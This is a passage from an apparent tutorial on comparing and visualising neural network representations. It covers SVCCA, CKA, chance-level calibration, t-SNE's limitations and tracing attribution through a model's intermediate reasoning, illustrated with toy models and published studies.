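Step 3 matters because CCA gives every direction the same weight, and Raghu and colleagues found that many low-variance directions are mostly noise. They also tested whether the directions SVCCA ranks highest matter for a network's accuracy. They kept only the top 25 SVCCA directions in a 512-neuron layer of an image classifier, and accuracy stayed nearly the same without retraining. When they kept randomly chosen neurons instead, they needed far more of them to reach the same accuracy.

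We can compute SVCCA by hand for model A's input layer (g, n, t) and its hidden layer (h1, h2), using each of the eight word combinations once. The hidden number h2 equals t, so the first correlation is 1. h1 has a correlation of −0.71 with "not" and 0 with "good", because "good" raises h1 when "not" is absent and lowers it by the same amount when "not" is present. CCA can flip the sign of a direction, so the second correlation is 0.71 and the score is about 0.85. The score looks high even though it reflects none of the connection between "good" and h1, which is the model's only non-linear step.

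### Models A and B get a perfect score

Models A and B have the same hidden layer, so every correlation between their hidden layers is 1. Their SVCCA similarity is therefore also 1, even though the models disagree on "not good, sponsored". They differ only in the weights after the hidden layer, which SVCCA doesn't use here. If we compare the models' output scores instead, the SVCCA similarity drops to 0.58.

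The score also stays the same if we rotate a layer's activations, rescale them or apply any other invertible linear map to the directions kept in step 3. For example, we could replace (h1, h2) with (h1 + h2, h1 − h2) in one model and still get a score of 1. This is useful because the next layer can undo such a map by adjusting its weights, so the choice of coordinates is arbitrary. The drawback is that a direction that determines the model's output counts no more toward the score than one that has no effect on it.

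Scale can still affect which directions SVCCA keeps under the 99% rule. The rescaled version of model A from the TCAV example stores sponsorship as 10t and makes the same predictions as the original. Its direction for praise and criticism has only 2% of the layer's variance, but SVCCA still keeps it. If model A stored sponsorship as 20t, that share would fall to 0.5% and SVCCA would drop the direction. The score against the original layer would still be 1, because the one remaining direction has a perfect match there, but the comparison would no longer cover praise or criticism.

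Raghu and colleagues also correlated layers with the logits of single classes to see where in an image network information about a class appears. Information about the "fire truck" class appeared in earlier layers than information about four dog breeds. This variant uses the output, but it wouldn't distinguish A from B at the hidden layer. Both models compute their scores as weighted sums of h1 and h2, so both scores correlate perfectly with the layer.

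### How similar are two unrelated layers?

Two layers with nothing in common still get a score above 0. Suppose we use 101 texts, the activations are random, and each layer has 50 directions left after step 3. Centring leaves 100 dimensions in which the values for the texts can vary. Each layer's directions span a random half of those dimensions, so a direction from one layer has, on average, half of its squared length inside the other layer's half. The squared correlations therefore average 50/100 = 0.5. SVCCA averages the correlations rather than their squares, which gives about 0.64.

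| Number of texts | Mean squared correlation by chance | SVCCA by chance |
|---|---|---|
| 51 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 101 | 0.50 | 0.64 |
| 201 | 0.25 | 0.44 |
| 501 | 0.10 | 0.27 |
| 5,001 | 0.01 | 0.08 |

With 51 texts, each layer spans the whole space, so SVCCA makes any two layers look identical. The similarity expected by chance falls with more texts and rises with more directions, so wide models can seem more alike than narrow ones just because of their width.

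Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, propose a correction that works for SVCCA and other similarity measures. They shuffle the rows of one table, so that each text's activation in one model meets the activation for some other text in the second model, and compute the score again. In their tests with artificial data they repeat this 200 times. Among the 201 scores, including the real one, the 191st from the bottom serves as a threshold τ. For a measure with a maximum of 1, the calibrated score is

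calibrated score = max[(score − τ) / (1 − τ), 0]

If τ is 0.65, a raw score of 0.70 becomes a calibrated score of 0.05/0.35, or about 0.14. When the layers are unrelated, the calibrated score exceeds zero at most 5% of the time.

This guarantee assumes that the rows are interchangeable. Tokens from the same text usually aren't, so shuffling whole texts is safer with token activations. The baseline is also easy to beat, because two models given the same texts may both encode length or topic, and that alone can raise their similarity score above the score for shuffled data.

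### What an LSTM learns first

Saphra and Lopez (2018), in *Understanding Learning Dynamics Of Language Models with SVCCA*, used the method to find out in what order a language model learns different kinds of information. They trained an LSTM, an older type of network that reads a text word by word and keeps a memory of what it has read, on 227 million tokens of Wikipedia. They trained separate LSTMs, called taggers, to predict a property of the next word, such as its part of speech, its category of meaning or the article it came from, which stood for the topic. After each of 50 passes through the training data, they compared the language model's layers with the corresponding layers of the finished taggers. They reasoned that a language model that encodes parts of speech should resemble a network trained to predict them.

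Saphra and Lopez compared two language models that differed only in their starting weights. Their similarity was about 0.64, so Saphra and Lopez didn't expect any tagger to exceed that. For a lower reference point, they trained taggers on randomly shuffled tags. These taggers still had some similarity to the language model, probably because the structure of the text shapes a network's activations even when the labels are random.

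The 0.64 equals the chance level for 101 texts in the table above, but the tagger comparisons used a test corpus of 191,000 tokens. With that many independent examples, the SVCCA expected by chance would be only about 0.04, even with 500 directions per layer.

The language model's recurrent layers, which carry the LSTM's memory, were most similar to those of the part-of-speech tagger. They were least similar to the topic tagger's, and that similarity took the longest to stabilise, though it rose during training. Saphra and Lopez conclude that the model learns parts of speech earlier than topic. The embedding layers, by contrast, started out very similar to the taggers' and became less similar as the model specialised in predicting words.

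The order is plausible, but SVCCA gives only indirect evidence for it. The topic tagger was consistently less similar to the language model than a tagger trained on shuffled topics. Saphra and Lopez suggest that the language model had discarded the wider context early on, but the result also shows that these scores depend on much more than how well a model encodes a topic. The topic tagger was also less accurate at its own task, at 36% compared with 50% for the simpler of the two part-of-speech taggers. When the taggers labelled the current word instead of the next one, that part-of-speech tagger lost its consistent lead.

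Saphra and Lopez also tried probes on the same model. They concluded that probes are unsuitable for studying how a model learns, because the probes' results stayed fairly stable during training while the language model improved a lot. Another possibility is that the information was present early and training mainly changed how it was arranged, which affects SVCCA more than a flexible probe.

Results also differ on which layers settle first. Raghu and colleagues found that layers near the input reach their final form first, and showed that engineers can save computation by freezing those layers partway through training. Saphra and Lopez found that the first layer of their two-layer model settled slightly after the second, and they think their much larger training set may explain the difference.

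### Matching the features of two Gemma models

The more recent *Semantic Convergence* (Son, Rathore and colleagues, 2025) applies SVCCA to the features of sparse autoencoders instead of to raw activations. It compares Google's Gemma-2 models with 2 billion and 9 billion parameters. Son, Rathore and colleagues paired each feature of one model with the feature of the other whose activations correlated with it most strongly, using each feature only once. They then ran SVCCA on the weights of the matched features, so the rows of the two tables were features rather than texts. The score measured whether the two models arrange the matched features in similar ways.

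The highest SVCCA score was 0.73, between layer 14 of the smaller model and layer 19 of the larger one. Early layers scored around 0.35. When Son and colleagues paired features at random, the average scores were between 0.005 and 0.034, so chance can't explain the similarity. The matching step doesn't guarantee a high score either, because it matched features by their activations, while SVCCA compared their weights.

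Other measures only partly agreed with SVCCA. Representational similarity analysis, which checks whether two models rank pairs of items by similarity in the same way, showed the same pattern across layers but peaked at only 0.22. Before the researchers filtered out features for things like punctuation, the average correlation between matched features' activations was highest for layer 22 of the small model and layer 39 of the large one. But layer 39 had one of the weaker SVCCA results, averaging 0.37.

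Son and colleagues also selected features for groups of words. For words about emotions and time, the SVCCA score was 0.62, compared with 0.13 for random pairings. For words about countries and people, it was 0.03. Son and colleagues suggest that the models rarely group countries with people during training, but the two results come from different pairs of layers, so the choice of layers might explain part of the difference.

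They conclude from the overall similarity that engineers can develop interpretability tools on the smaller model and use them unchanged on the larger one. Models A and B show why this is risky. If we tested model B and found that "sponsored" has no effect, we might assume the same of model A because their SVCCA score is perfect. A tool for finding features might work on both of two similar models, but we still have to test the effect of each feature in each model.

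### CKA: comparing pairs of texts

Kornblith and colleagues proposed centered kernel alignment (CKA) in 2019. They objected that a measure unaffected by any invertible linear map can't distinguish layers that have at least as many independent directions as there are examples, which is the problem we saw with 51 texts. CKA is unaffected by rotation and changes in overall scale, but it changes when some directions grow relative to others.

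CKA starts from the centred tables X and Y. For each pair of texts i and j, it multiplies their activations entry by entry and adds up the products. This gives Kᵢⱼ for the first layer and Lᵢⱼ for the second, which are large when the layer treats the two texts as similar. Linear CKA is then

CKA = Σ KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ / √(Σ Kᵢⱼ² · Σ Lᵢⱼ²)

where the sums run over all pairs, including each text with itself. The score is high when texts that are similar in one layer are also similar in the other. The next table compares the two measures on our toy models, using each of the eight word combinations once.

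| Comparison | SVCCA | CKA |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden layers of A and B | 1 | 1 |
| A's hidden layer, with sponsorship stored as t or as 10t | 1 | 0.47 |
| A's input layer and hidden layer | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| Output scores of A and B | 0.58 | 0.33 |

CKA also ignores later weights, so it too gives A and B a perfect score. In the second row, it drops to 0.47 for two versions of model A that make identical predictions. CKA gives more weight to directions with large variance, whether or not they matter more to the output.

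In *Similarity Analysis of Contextual Word Representation Models*, Wu, Belinkov and colleagues (2020) used SVCCA and CKA to compare five families of early language models: ELMo, BERT, GPT, GPT-2 and XLNet. They found many pairs of single neurons that behaved alike within a model, but few across families. Yet CKA showed fairly high similarity between whole layers of different models, especially lower layers, and SVCCA showed the same to a lesser extent. We would expect this if the models store similar information in different mixes of neurons.

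Models from the same family were the most alike. Part of this similarity may come from their training data, which differed between families. Wu and colleagues found that even untrained models resembled models from their own family more than those from another, so the architecture alone produces some similarity.

Wu and colleagues then used CKA to compare BERT and XLNet before and after fine-tuning, which is further training for a specific task. The top layers changed the most. When they froze the lower layers during fine-tuning, the models performed about as well as when every layer could change. This result supports the similarity scores with evidence about behaviour, which few studies of this kind provide.

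### When the measures disagree

*Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* (Ding, Denain and Steinhardt, 2021) argues that a good similarity measure should respond to changes that affect what a network can do, and not to other changes. It compares CKA with PWCCA and orthogonal Procrustes. PWCCA is related to SVCCA and weights the correlations by how much they contribute to the original activations. Orthogonal Procrustes rotates one layer's activations to bring them as close as possible to the other's, then measures the remaining distance.

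They first compared BERT models that differed only in their random seed, which sets the starting weights. According to PWCCA, layer 7 of one model was further from layer 7 of the other than from any layer in its own model. CKA did better, placing layer 7 closer to its counterpart than to layers 4 or 10 of its own model.

A second test reversed the ranking. Ding and colleagues deleted directions from BERT's last layer, lowest variance first, until a measure gave a larger difference from the full layer than it gave between two random seeds. They also trained a probe to predict sentiment from the remaining directions. The probe's accuracy on the full layer was 80%, compared with 50% for guessing.

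| Measure | Directions deleted before it notices | Probe accuracy at that point |
|---|---|---|
| PWCCA | 55% | 75% |
| Orthogonal Procrustes | 85% | 70% |
| CKA | 97% | 63% |

CKA did not detect the loss of most of the sentiment information because it lay in directions with little variance. In model A with sponsorship stored as 10t, praise would be such a direction. Deleting that direction would leave CKA at almost 1, although the model could no longer distinguish "good" from "not good".

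Across a larger set of tests, orthogonal Procrustes was the most consistent of the three. But several of these tests define a layer's function by a probe's accuracy, which shows only that information is present. Other tests use the whole model's accuracy on unusual inputs, which is closer to what we want to know. On one group of those tests, no measure did significantly better than chance.

Ding and colleagues tested PWCCA, not SVCCA, so we can't tell from these results exactly how SVCCA would score. But the results show that a claim that two layers are similar is incomplete without the name of the measure used. A researcher who wants to know whether fine-tuning changed a model could reach opposite conclusions with PWCCA and CKA.

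### High scores between unrelated language models

CKA also has a chance level, which can be close to 1. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (Tang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared two unrelated sets of random activations, each with 200 examples and 8,192 dimensions, and got a CKA score of 0.976. The expected score for such data is roughly d / (d + n), where d is the number of dimensions and n the number of examples. Random vectors in so many dimensions are nearly perpendicular, so each example resembles only itself. K and L therefore look alike because both have large numbers on the diagonal and small ones elsewhere. A debiased version of CKA that leaves out the diagonal gave 0.001.

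Some methods for detecting stolen models treat a high CKA score as a sign that one model derives from another. Tang and colleagues compared the activations of seven language models with no such relationship, including Llama-3.1-8b and Mistral-7b, on 200 questions. Even with debiased CKA, every pair scored between 0.61 and 0.80, with an average of 0.69. One detection method classifies models as unrelated only if they score below 0.5.

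When Tang and colleagues replaced all the weights in the seven models with random ones, the average similarity fell to 0.46. Training therefore accounts for much of the similarity, but untrained networks still score far above zero when they process the same texts. A comparison with shuffled texts would not reveal this, because shuffling also destroys the similarity that comes from the shared inputs. Untrained versions of the same models are a more demanding baseline for a claim about what two models have learned.

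High similarity didn't reliably show that two models were related either. The base version of Qwen3-1.7b had a similarity of 0.685 to an unrelated base model, Qwen2.5-7b, and 0.674 to its instruction-tuned version.

### Do capable models converge?

In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, that neural networks develop increasingly similar representations as they grow, even when one network processes images and another processes text. Gröger and colleagues repeated the analysis on 1,024 images with matching texts, using 204 pairs of models, each with one vision model and one language model.

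Studies of this kind usually compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match. Two models with 32 layers each have 1,024 pairs of layers, so some pairs will score well by chance, and deeper models have more pairs that could. To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues shuffle the examples in the same way for all layers and find the best match again. They set the threshold from these best matches instead of from the scores of single pairs.

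Before calibration, CKA rose with the language model's capability (correlation 0.86). After calibration, the correlation was 0.45, and Gröger and colleagues saw no systematic increase with model size. SVCCA and orthogonal Procrustes also lost their upward trends.

One kind of similarity did keep increasing with capability. For each example, the researchers found the ten nearest neighbours in each model and counted how many appeared in both lists. The overlap expected by chance is 10/1,023, or about 1%, however wide the models are. This overlap correlated with capability at about 0.85 both before and after calibration. So more capable models agree more on which examples are close to each other, but not on how far apart the examples are. Gröger and colleagues call this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis.

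Gröger and colleagues' result is consistent with the high scores that Tang and colleagues found. Tang and colleagues measured how similar seven language models are, while Gröger and colleagues asked whether vision and language models become more similar as they become more capable. Gröger and colleagues don't claim to have refuted the earlier hypothesis. They found little evidence for global convergence in their setting, and models that converged globally would also share neighbours.

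Agreement between models also doesn't measure their quality. Umar and Laio (2026), in *Signal-to-Noise Ratio and Sample Size Govern Representational Alignment in Neural Networks*, trained pairs of networks on separate noisy samples of the same task and checked whether examples that are close in one network are close in the other. For simple linear networks with equally strong signal and noise, their formula gives a correlation of 0.17 between the two networks' learned directions when there are half as many training examples as input dimensions. The correlation falls to 0 when there are as many examples as dimensions and rises to 0.5 when there are twice as many. Networks trained on real data showed a similar dip, and networks that did better on new data were not always more alike.

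### Same outputs, different layers

Models A and B have identical hidden layers and different outputs. Two models can also have different hidden layers and identical outputs, which matters for machine unlearning, which means changing a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never seen certain data. Yong, Ong and Chan (2026) studied this in *Erased, but Not Gone*, using image classifiers that were supposed to forget one class. As a reference, they trained ten models from scratch without that class.

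On images of the forgotten class, another model trained from scratch without that class had an average CKA of 0.800 with the ten reference models. Two unlearning methods, SCRUB and SSD, reduced accuracy on the class to 0% and kept it above 97% on the others, so judging by the outputs, both had worked. But the models they produced had CKA scores of only 0.517 and 0.603 with the reference models, close to the original model's 0.580 before unlearning.

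The ten reference models help in interpreting these numbers because they show how much CKA varies between models trained without the class. But a low score alone doesn't prove that information about the class remains. Storing sponsorship as 10t lowered CKA to 0.47 without changing the information in model A or its outputs, and another unlearning method scored 0.017 mainly because it had damaged the whole network. Yong and colleagues therefore also retrained the unlearned models on a small part of the deleted data, and they report that the leftover differences made the class easier to relearn.

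## What can be read from a t-SNE plot of a model's activations?

t-SNE (t-distributed stochastic neighbor embedding) draws a layer's activations as dots in a plane, one per text or token. A layer of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model has 4,096 numbers per token, so a flat picture has to give up most of the layout. When van der Maaten and Hinton introduced the method in *Visualizing Data using t-SNE* (2008), they gave priority to keeping close neighbours close.

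### From activations to dots

t-SNE first turns distances into probabilities. If activations i and j are a distance dᵢⱼ apart, the probability that i would pick j as its neighbour is

p(j|i) = exp(−dᵢⱼ² / 2σᵢ²) / Σₖ exp(−dᵢₖ² / 2σᵢ²)

where the sum runs over all activations except i. The width σᵢ determines how far i looks for neighbours. The user doesn't set it directly, but chooses a perplexity, and the program adjusts each σᵢ until

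2^H(i) = perplexity, where H(i) = −Σⱼ p(j|i) log₂ p(j|i)

An activation that gave equal probability to 30 others and none to the rest would have a perplexity of exactly 30. Perplexity is therefore a smooth count of neighbours, and van der Maaten and Hinton give 5 to 50 as typical values. In crowded regions σᵢ is small, and in sparse ones it is large. The program then combines the two directions for each pair, with n as the number of activations:

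pᵢⱼ = [p(j|i) + p(i|j)] / 2n

The dots need probabilities too. For dots yᵢ and yⱼ, t-SNE uses

qᵢⱼ = (1 + ‖yᵢ − yⱼ‖²)⁻¹ / Σ (1 + ‖yₖ − yₗ‖²)⁻¹

with the sum over all pairs of different dots. This curve falls much more slowly than the exponential. At a distance of 3, the term (1 + 9)⁻¹ is 0.1, while exp(−9) is about 0.0001. The slow fall, or heavy tail, compensates for the lack of room in a plane. Doubling the radius around a point gives 1,024 times as much space in ten dimensions but only 4 times as much in two, so moderately distant points have to move much further out in the plot.

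Finally, t-SNE moves the dots to make the two sets of probabilities match. It minimises the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

KL = Σ pᵢⱼ log(pᵢⱼ / qᵢⱼ)

Two dots attract each other when pᵢⱼ is larger than qᵢⱼ and repel when it is smaller. The penalty is much larger for drawing close neighbours far apart than for drawing distant activations close together. At the start, the program multiplies every pᵢⱼ by a constant, which van der Maaten and Hinton set to 4 for the first 50 of 1,000 steps. This "early exaggeration" pulls neighbours into tight clumps with empty space between them, so that whole clumps can move past each other.

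### Neighbours survive, sizes and distances don't

Van der Maaten and Hinton tested a version of t-SNE for large datasets on images of handwritten digits. A classifier that copied the label of the nearest image had an error rate of 5.75% using the original 784 pixels and 5.13% using the plot's two coordinates, so the plot had kept similar images close enough together to identify the digits.

The size of a cluster in the plot doesn't reliably show how spread out its activations are, because σᵢ adapts to the local density. In *How to Use t-SNE Effectively*, Wattenberg, Viégas and Johnson (2016) plotted two clusters, one ten times as spread out as the other, and they came out about equally large. Distances between clusters can also be misleading. They plotted three clusters of 50 points, with one pair five times as far apart as another. The plot showed this difference at a perplexity of 50,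 but at lower values the clusters looked equally spaced. With 200 points per cluster, none of the perplexities they tried showed the difference well.

t-SNE can lose all information about the distances between groups, as models A and B show. Their hidden layer has only two numbers, so we could plot it directly. The six possible activations would form a grid with "not good" on the left, "good" on the right and reviews without either in the middle. Suppose instead that we run t-SNE with a perplexity of 30 on 100 reviews for each activation. Each review has the same activation as 99 others, which is more than 30 neighbours, so σᵢ shrinks towards zero and all the probability goes to those 99. Pairs of reviews in different groups get a probability of zero, whether the groups are next to each other or at opposite corners of the grid. The plot will show six clumps, arranged in a way unrelated to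 praise or criticism.

A t-SNE plot can also show clumps when the data has no groups. Wattenberg and colleagues sampled 500 points from a single round cloud in 100 dimensions. At a perplexity of 2, the plot showed what looked like dramatic clusters. At a perplexity of 30, the points were spread out evenly.

### The same plot from much weaker clusters

Adding the same amount to every squared distance from an activation doesn't change the probabilities p(j|i). Suppose an activation has two neighbours at squared distances of 1 and 4, and σᵢ = 1. Their terms are exp(−0.5) and exp(−2), which give probabilities of 0.82 and 0.18. Now add 100 to both squared distances. Each term gets an extra factor of exp(−50), which cancels when we divide by the sum, so the probabilities are still 0.82 and 0.18. The perplexity is also unchanged, so σᵢ stays the same. But the further neighbour, which was twice as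 far away as the nearer one, is now only √(104/101), or about 1.015, times as far away.

We can add 100 to the squared distance between every two activations by giving each activation its own extra dimension, in which it has the value √50 and all the others have 0. Any two activations then differ by √50 in two of the new dimensions, which adds 50 + 50 = 100.

Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025), in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably*, use this invariance to show how little a plot reveals about the strength of clusters. They measure strength with the silhouette score. For each point, a is the average distance to the other members of its cluster and b is the average distance to the nearest other cluster:

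silhouette = (b − a) / max(a, b)

The average silhouette score over all points is close to 1 for tight, distant clusters and 0 when there is no separation. If points are 1 apart within each of two clusters and 2 apart between them, the score is 0.5. Adding 100 to every squared distance between points lowers it to 1 − √(101/104), or about 0.015. t-SNE computes the same input probabilities in both cases, so it can produce the same plots.

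Bergam and colleagues prove that any dataset can be altered to shrink its silhouette score by any factor without changing the set of plots t-SNE can converge to. Even a plot with a perfect score of 1 can come from data with a score arbitrarily close to 0. They also built such an "impostor" for a real dataset of 2,638 single cells, each described by 50 numbers. The t-SNE plots of the real and impostor data were nearly indistinguishable, although the clusters in the impostor data were far weaker.

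t-SNE is unstable, meaning that small changes in the data can change the plot a lot. Adding the same amount to every squared distance and rescaling leaves the plot unchanged, but it brings the distances closer to equal. Repeating this can make two datasets almost identical even though their plots remain completely different. Bergam and colleagues started with 200 equidistant points, changed their distances by about 1% in several ways, and got very different plots. This can matter in practice because many high-dimensional datasets have nearly equal distances between points.

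The clusters in an impostor's plot still reflect which points are close to each other in the original data. Adding a constant keeps the order of the distances, so each point has the same nearest neighbour in the impostor as in the original. The invariance can also help, as Bergam and colleagues acknowledge. Independent noise in thousands of dimensions adds roughly the same amount to every squared distance, and t-SNE ignores that amount. In their tests with two noisy clusters, the plot looked much the same in 4,000 dimensions as in 250, although the distances had become far more uniform. But a reader can't tell from the plot whether the gap between two clusters is large compared with the spread within them.

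Before running t-SNE, many users reduce their data with principal component analysis (PCA), which keeps the directions of greatest variance. This step breaks the exact invariance, but Bergam and colleagues still found datasets with similar plots and very different silhouette scores.

### One point too many, and outliers that vanish

t-SNE can also fail to show strong clusters. Bergam and colleagues drew 400 points from two clusters in 2,000 dimensions, and t-SNE separated them clearly. They then added one point at the average of all the others, and the two clusters disappeared from the t-SNE plot, while a PCA plot hardly changed. In so many dimensions, two random points are nearly at right angles as seen from the centre, so they are about √2 times as far from each other as from the centre. The added point therefore became the nearest neighbour of most of the others and received a large share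 of the probability that t-SNE assigns to each point's neighbours.

The effect also occurs with text. Bergam and colleagues used activations from RoBERTa for 2,225 BBC news articles on five topics. Adding 220 artificial points, placed to connect the topics, halved the silhouette score of the original articles in the plot. The experiment shows that a plot can hide clusters, but researchers are unlikely to add such points by accident, so it doesn't show that this happens often.

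t-SNE can also hide outliers by drawing them towards other points. The probabilities p(j|i) add up to 1 for every activation, so even an extreme outlier has neighbours that attract its dot. Bergam and colleagues measure an outlier by the gap between it and the other points, divided by the width of those points (or by 1, if they are narrower than that). They prove that in a large t-SNE plot this ratio can't be much above 3.27, whatever it was in the data, and in practice they seldom saw more than 0.2. On financial data with 50 fraudulent users among 5,050, PCA mostly kept the fraudulent users apart, while t-SNE mixed them with everyone else. Someone who looks for unusual prompts in a t-SNE plot of a language model's activations could miss them for the same reason.

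### What the proofs guarantee

The theory also has good news. Shaham and Steinerberger showed in *Stochastic Neighbor Embedding separates well-separated clusters* (2017) that the best possible layout under t-SNE's predecessor keeps such clusters apart. Linderman and Steinerberger (2017), in *Clustering with t-SNE, provably*, then analysed early exaggeration and proved that it recovers well-separated clusters. But their proof mainly shows that each cluster shrinks, and Arora, Hu and Kothari (2018), in *An Analysis of the t-SNE Algorithm for Data Visualization*, point out that shrinking clusters could still land on top of each other. They filled this gap for data that meets two conditions:

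1. Distances within a cluster are nearly equal. No two members are much closer than a typical distance for that cluster, and each member has at least 51% of the cluster within that distance.
2. Any two points from different clusters are somewhat further apart than this typical distance.

The clusters must also not be very small. Under these conditions, t-SNE with early exaggeration very probably draws every cluster separately. For round clouds with a standard deviation of 1 in d dimensions, the centres have to be roughly d^(1/4) apart, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. In 4,096 dimensions that distance is 8, although a typical point lies 64 from the centre of its own cloud. t-SNE can therefore separate clusters that overlap heavily in a PCA plot.

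These proofs show that sufficiently clear clusters in the data appear in the plot. The impostors show that the converse is false, so we can't infer from clusters in the plot that the data has clear clusters.

A layer can contain information that doesn't show up as clusters in a t-SNE plot. Suppose true and false statements form two Gaussian clouds in 4,096 dimensions, each with a standard deviation of 1 in every direction, and their centres are 4 apart. A classifier that uses only the direction between the centres is right 97.7% of the time. But squared distances average 8,192 within a cloud and 8,208 between clouds, with a standard deviation of about 181. t-SNE relies on the distances between points, so it could easily miss a difference of 16 and draw a single cloud. *Spatial Induction Heads* (2026), a study of small transformers that predict cellular automata, also warns that information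 can be present even where its t-SNE plots show no clusters.

*Some Theoretical Limitations of t-SNE* (Li and Mossel, April 2026) describes further limits. If all activations are equally far apart, every pair has the same pᵢⱼ, so a perfect match needs the same qᵢⱼ for every pair of dots. At most three dots in a plane can be equally far apart, so with more than three, the only perfect match puts them all on the same spot. The paper also proves that for random points on a high-dimensional sphere, if σ is fixed, the best layout puts nearly all the dots in a tiny area.

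The choice of σ explains the apparent contradiction between this result and the finding that nearly equidistant points can produce almost any plot. A fixed σ keeps tiny differences in distance tiny, but with a perplexity of 30, the program shrinks each σᵢ until about 30 neighbours stand out, which magnifies the differences. Li and Mossel found only limited collapse at the usual settings, and needed 100,000 dimensions to see the final plot shrink noticeably. They also note that existing guarantees for early exaggeration assume a multiplier that grows with the number of points, while common software uses 12. They add that later steps can change the plot a lot.

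One of their experiments, which is closer to practice, used 1,000 points from two opposite caps of a sphere in 20 dimensions. t-SNE separated the caps, but the arrangement within each one was close to meaningless, because dots that lay side by side often came from points that were far apart.

*A Hierarchical and Attentional Analysis of Argument Structure Constructions in BERT* (2026) uses t-SNE to study sentence patterns such as the ditransitive ("she gave him a book"). In layers 4 to 6, the ditransitive cluster could be split into smaller ones, which the paper takes as evidence that BERT groups similar sentences within a pattern. BERT may well do this, but splits inside a cluster are among the least reliable parts of a t-SNE plot. The claim would be much stronger if clustering the original activations produced the same subgroups.

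### True answers and false ones in Llama

*Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (Aiersilan, 2026) plots activations from layer 14 of Llama-3.1-8B. Each dot is the activation at the last token of an answer to a question from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. Half the answers are true and half are false. Aiersilan describes the true and false answers as forming distinct clusters.

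The paper also checked the claim in the original 4,096 dimensions by dividing the distance between the centres of the two groups by the spread within them. This ratio rose through the early layers and levelled off around the layers where probes did best. On answers left out of training, the best linear probe ranked a true answer above a false one 91.4% of the time and classified 82.5% of answers correctly.

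Llama's activations clearly contain information about whether an answer is true, but the probe gets more than one answer in six wrong, which doesn't suggest two cleanly separated groups. The probe figures may also be slightly too high, because the test set had only about 80 answers and Aiersilan picked the best layer by its score on that set. The benchmark supplied the answers, so the experiment shows what Llama computes when it reads a true or false answer, which may differ from what it computes when it writes one. The probe could also be picking up differences in how people word true and false answers. Probes also don't show whether Llama uses the information they find.

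### Do languages blend in the middle layers?

In an appendix, *Layer-Informed Fine-Tuning via Three-Stage Functional Segmentation of LLMs* (2026) presents t-SNE plots of every layer of Llama-3-8B-Instruct as it processed the same maths problems in different languages. It does the same for Qwen2-7B-Instruct, with logic problems as well. The dots clustered by language in layers near the input and the output, but the languages mixed in the middle layers. The appendix concludes that the middle layers encode more universal meanings instead of the surface form of the language.

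That is plausible, but the conclusion is based on how the appendix's plots look, and it combines two claims that need separate tests. The first is that the middle layers hold less information about the language. Mixed dots can't establish this, as the example with two overlapping clouds shows, but we could measure it by training a classifier to identify the language. The second claim is that the middle layers represent shared meaning. If they do, the nearest neighbour of a problem should usually be its own translation, not an unrelated problem of the same length or type. We can check this in the original activations, without a plot.

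*Evaluating Generalization and Representation Stability in Small LMs* (2025) compares its plots with a probe. It plots inputs for sentiment, addition and question answering in three sizes of GPT-2, and both the separation in the plots and the probe's accuracy increase with model size. The plots use a perplexity of only 3, which can create clumps even in noise, but noise wouldn't sort the inputs by task. A bigger problem is that a model could separate the three groups by vocabulary without representing the task, since sums contain digits and questions contain question words.

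### Checking a pattern

The easiest way to check a t-SNE plot is to run t-SNE again. Wattenberg and colleagues plotted points along a knotted loop five times at a perplexity of 2 and got several different shapes, while five runs at 50 looked identical. It makes sense to try several perplexities, all well below the number of points, and to let each run finish. Changing the random seed may do little if the software starts from a PCA layout, as it did in *Spatial Induction Heads*, so the starting layout should vary too. That paper is a good model for reporting because it gives the number of activations (6,400), the reduction from 128 to 50 dimensions by PCA, the perplexity (30), the number of steps (1,000) and the seed. Even if all the runs agree perfectly, they don't show how strong the clusters are, since every run has the same invariance.

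It helps to also plot the same activations with PCA, which doesn't stretch small gaps. Clusters that are far apart in the PCA plot are also far apart in the activations, though clusters that look close together may still be far apart. Li and Mossel placed ten clusters at equal distances from each other, and t-SNE displayed them well but PCA did not, because two directions can't separate all ten.

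The silhouette score in the original space shows which clusters exist only in the plot, but a low score doesn't mean that the groups are indistinguishable. In the example with true and false statements, the score would be about 0.001, although a classifier could reach 97.7% accuracy. It is therefore best to report both the score and a classifier's accuracy on new texts. New texts are essential if someone noticed and named a cluster only after looking at the plot, because almost any plot contains some pattern that seems meaningful.

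None of these checks can distinguish model A from model B. The table covers "sponsored", using the 600 reviews from the earlier example.

| Check | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| t-SNE plot of the hidden layer | six clumps | the same six clumps |
| Silhouette score, sponsored reviews against the rest | 0.39 | 0.39 |
| Classifier for "sponsored" on new reviews | 100% | 100% |
| Verdict on "not good, sponsored" when we set h2 to 0 | changes to negative | stays negative |

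Colouring the dots by each model's verdict would show that A and B disagree, but that information comes from the outputs, not the positions of the dots. Only the intervention in the last row distinguishes the two models. For Llama's true and false answers, the corresponding test would be to move activations from the centre of one group towards the centre of the other while the model decides whether a statement is true. We would then check whether this changes its verdict more than a move of the same length in another direction that separates the texts.

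## Can these tools trace the reasoning in generated text?

A classifier produces its answer in one run, but a language model that works through a problem generates intermediate results that become part of its input. A number in the prompt can therefore affect the final answer directly, or only through the intermediate text. *Tracing the Evidence* (2026) describes the same two routes for models that answer questions about images.

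### A sum in two steps

Suppose the prompt is "Ana has 3 pens, Ben has 4 and Cleo has 5. How many do they have together?" and the model writes "Ana and Ben have 7. All three have 12." Assume it gets 12 by adding the 5 from the prompt to the 7 it has just written. If we credit each number with its share of the sum, "7" gets 7/12 and "5" gets 5/12. The "3" and "4" in the prompt get no credit because this step doesn't read them.

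A map of the whole text would therefore be brightest on "7", the last intermediate result. A map of the prompt alone would highlight only "5", wrongly suggesting that Ana's and Ben's pens didn't matter. To include their pens, we also need the map for "7", which gives 3/7 to "3" and 4/7 to "4". Multiplying these fractions by 7/12, the contribution of "7" to the answer, gives 3/12 for "3" and 4/12 for "4".

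| Number | Direct share of "12" | Share after following "7" back |
|---|---|---|
| "3" | 0 | 7/12 · 3/7 = 3/12 |
| "4" | 0 | 7/12 · 4/7 = 4/12 |
| "5" | 5/12 | 5/12 |
| "7" (written by the model) | 7/12 | passed on to "3" and "4" |

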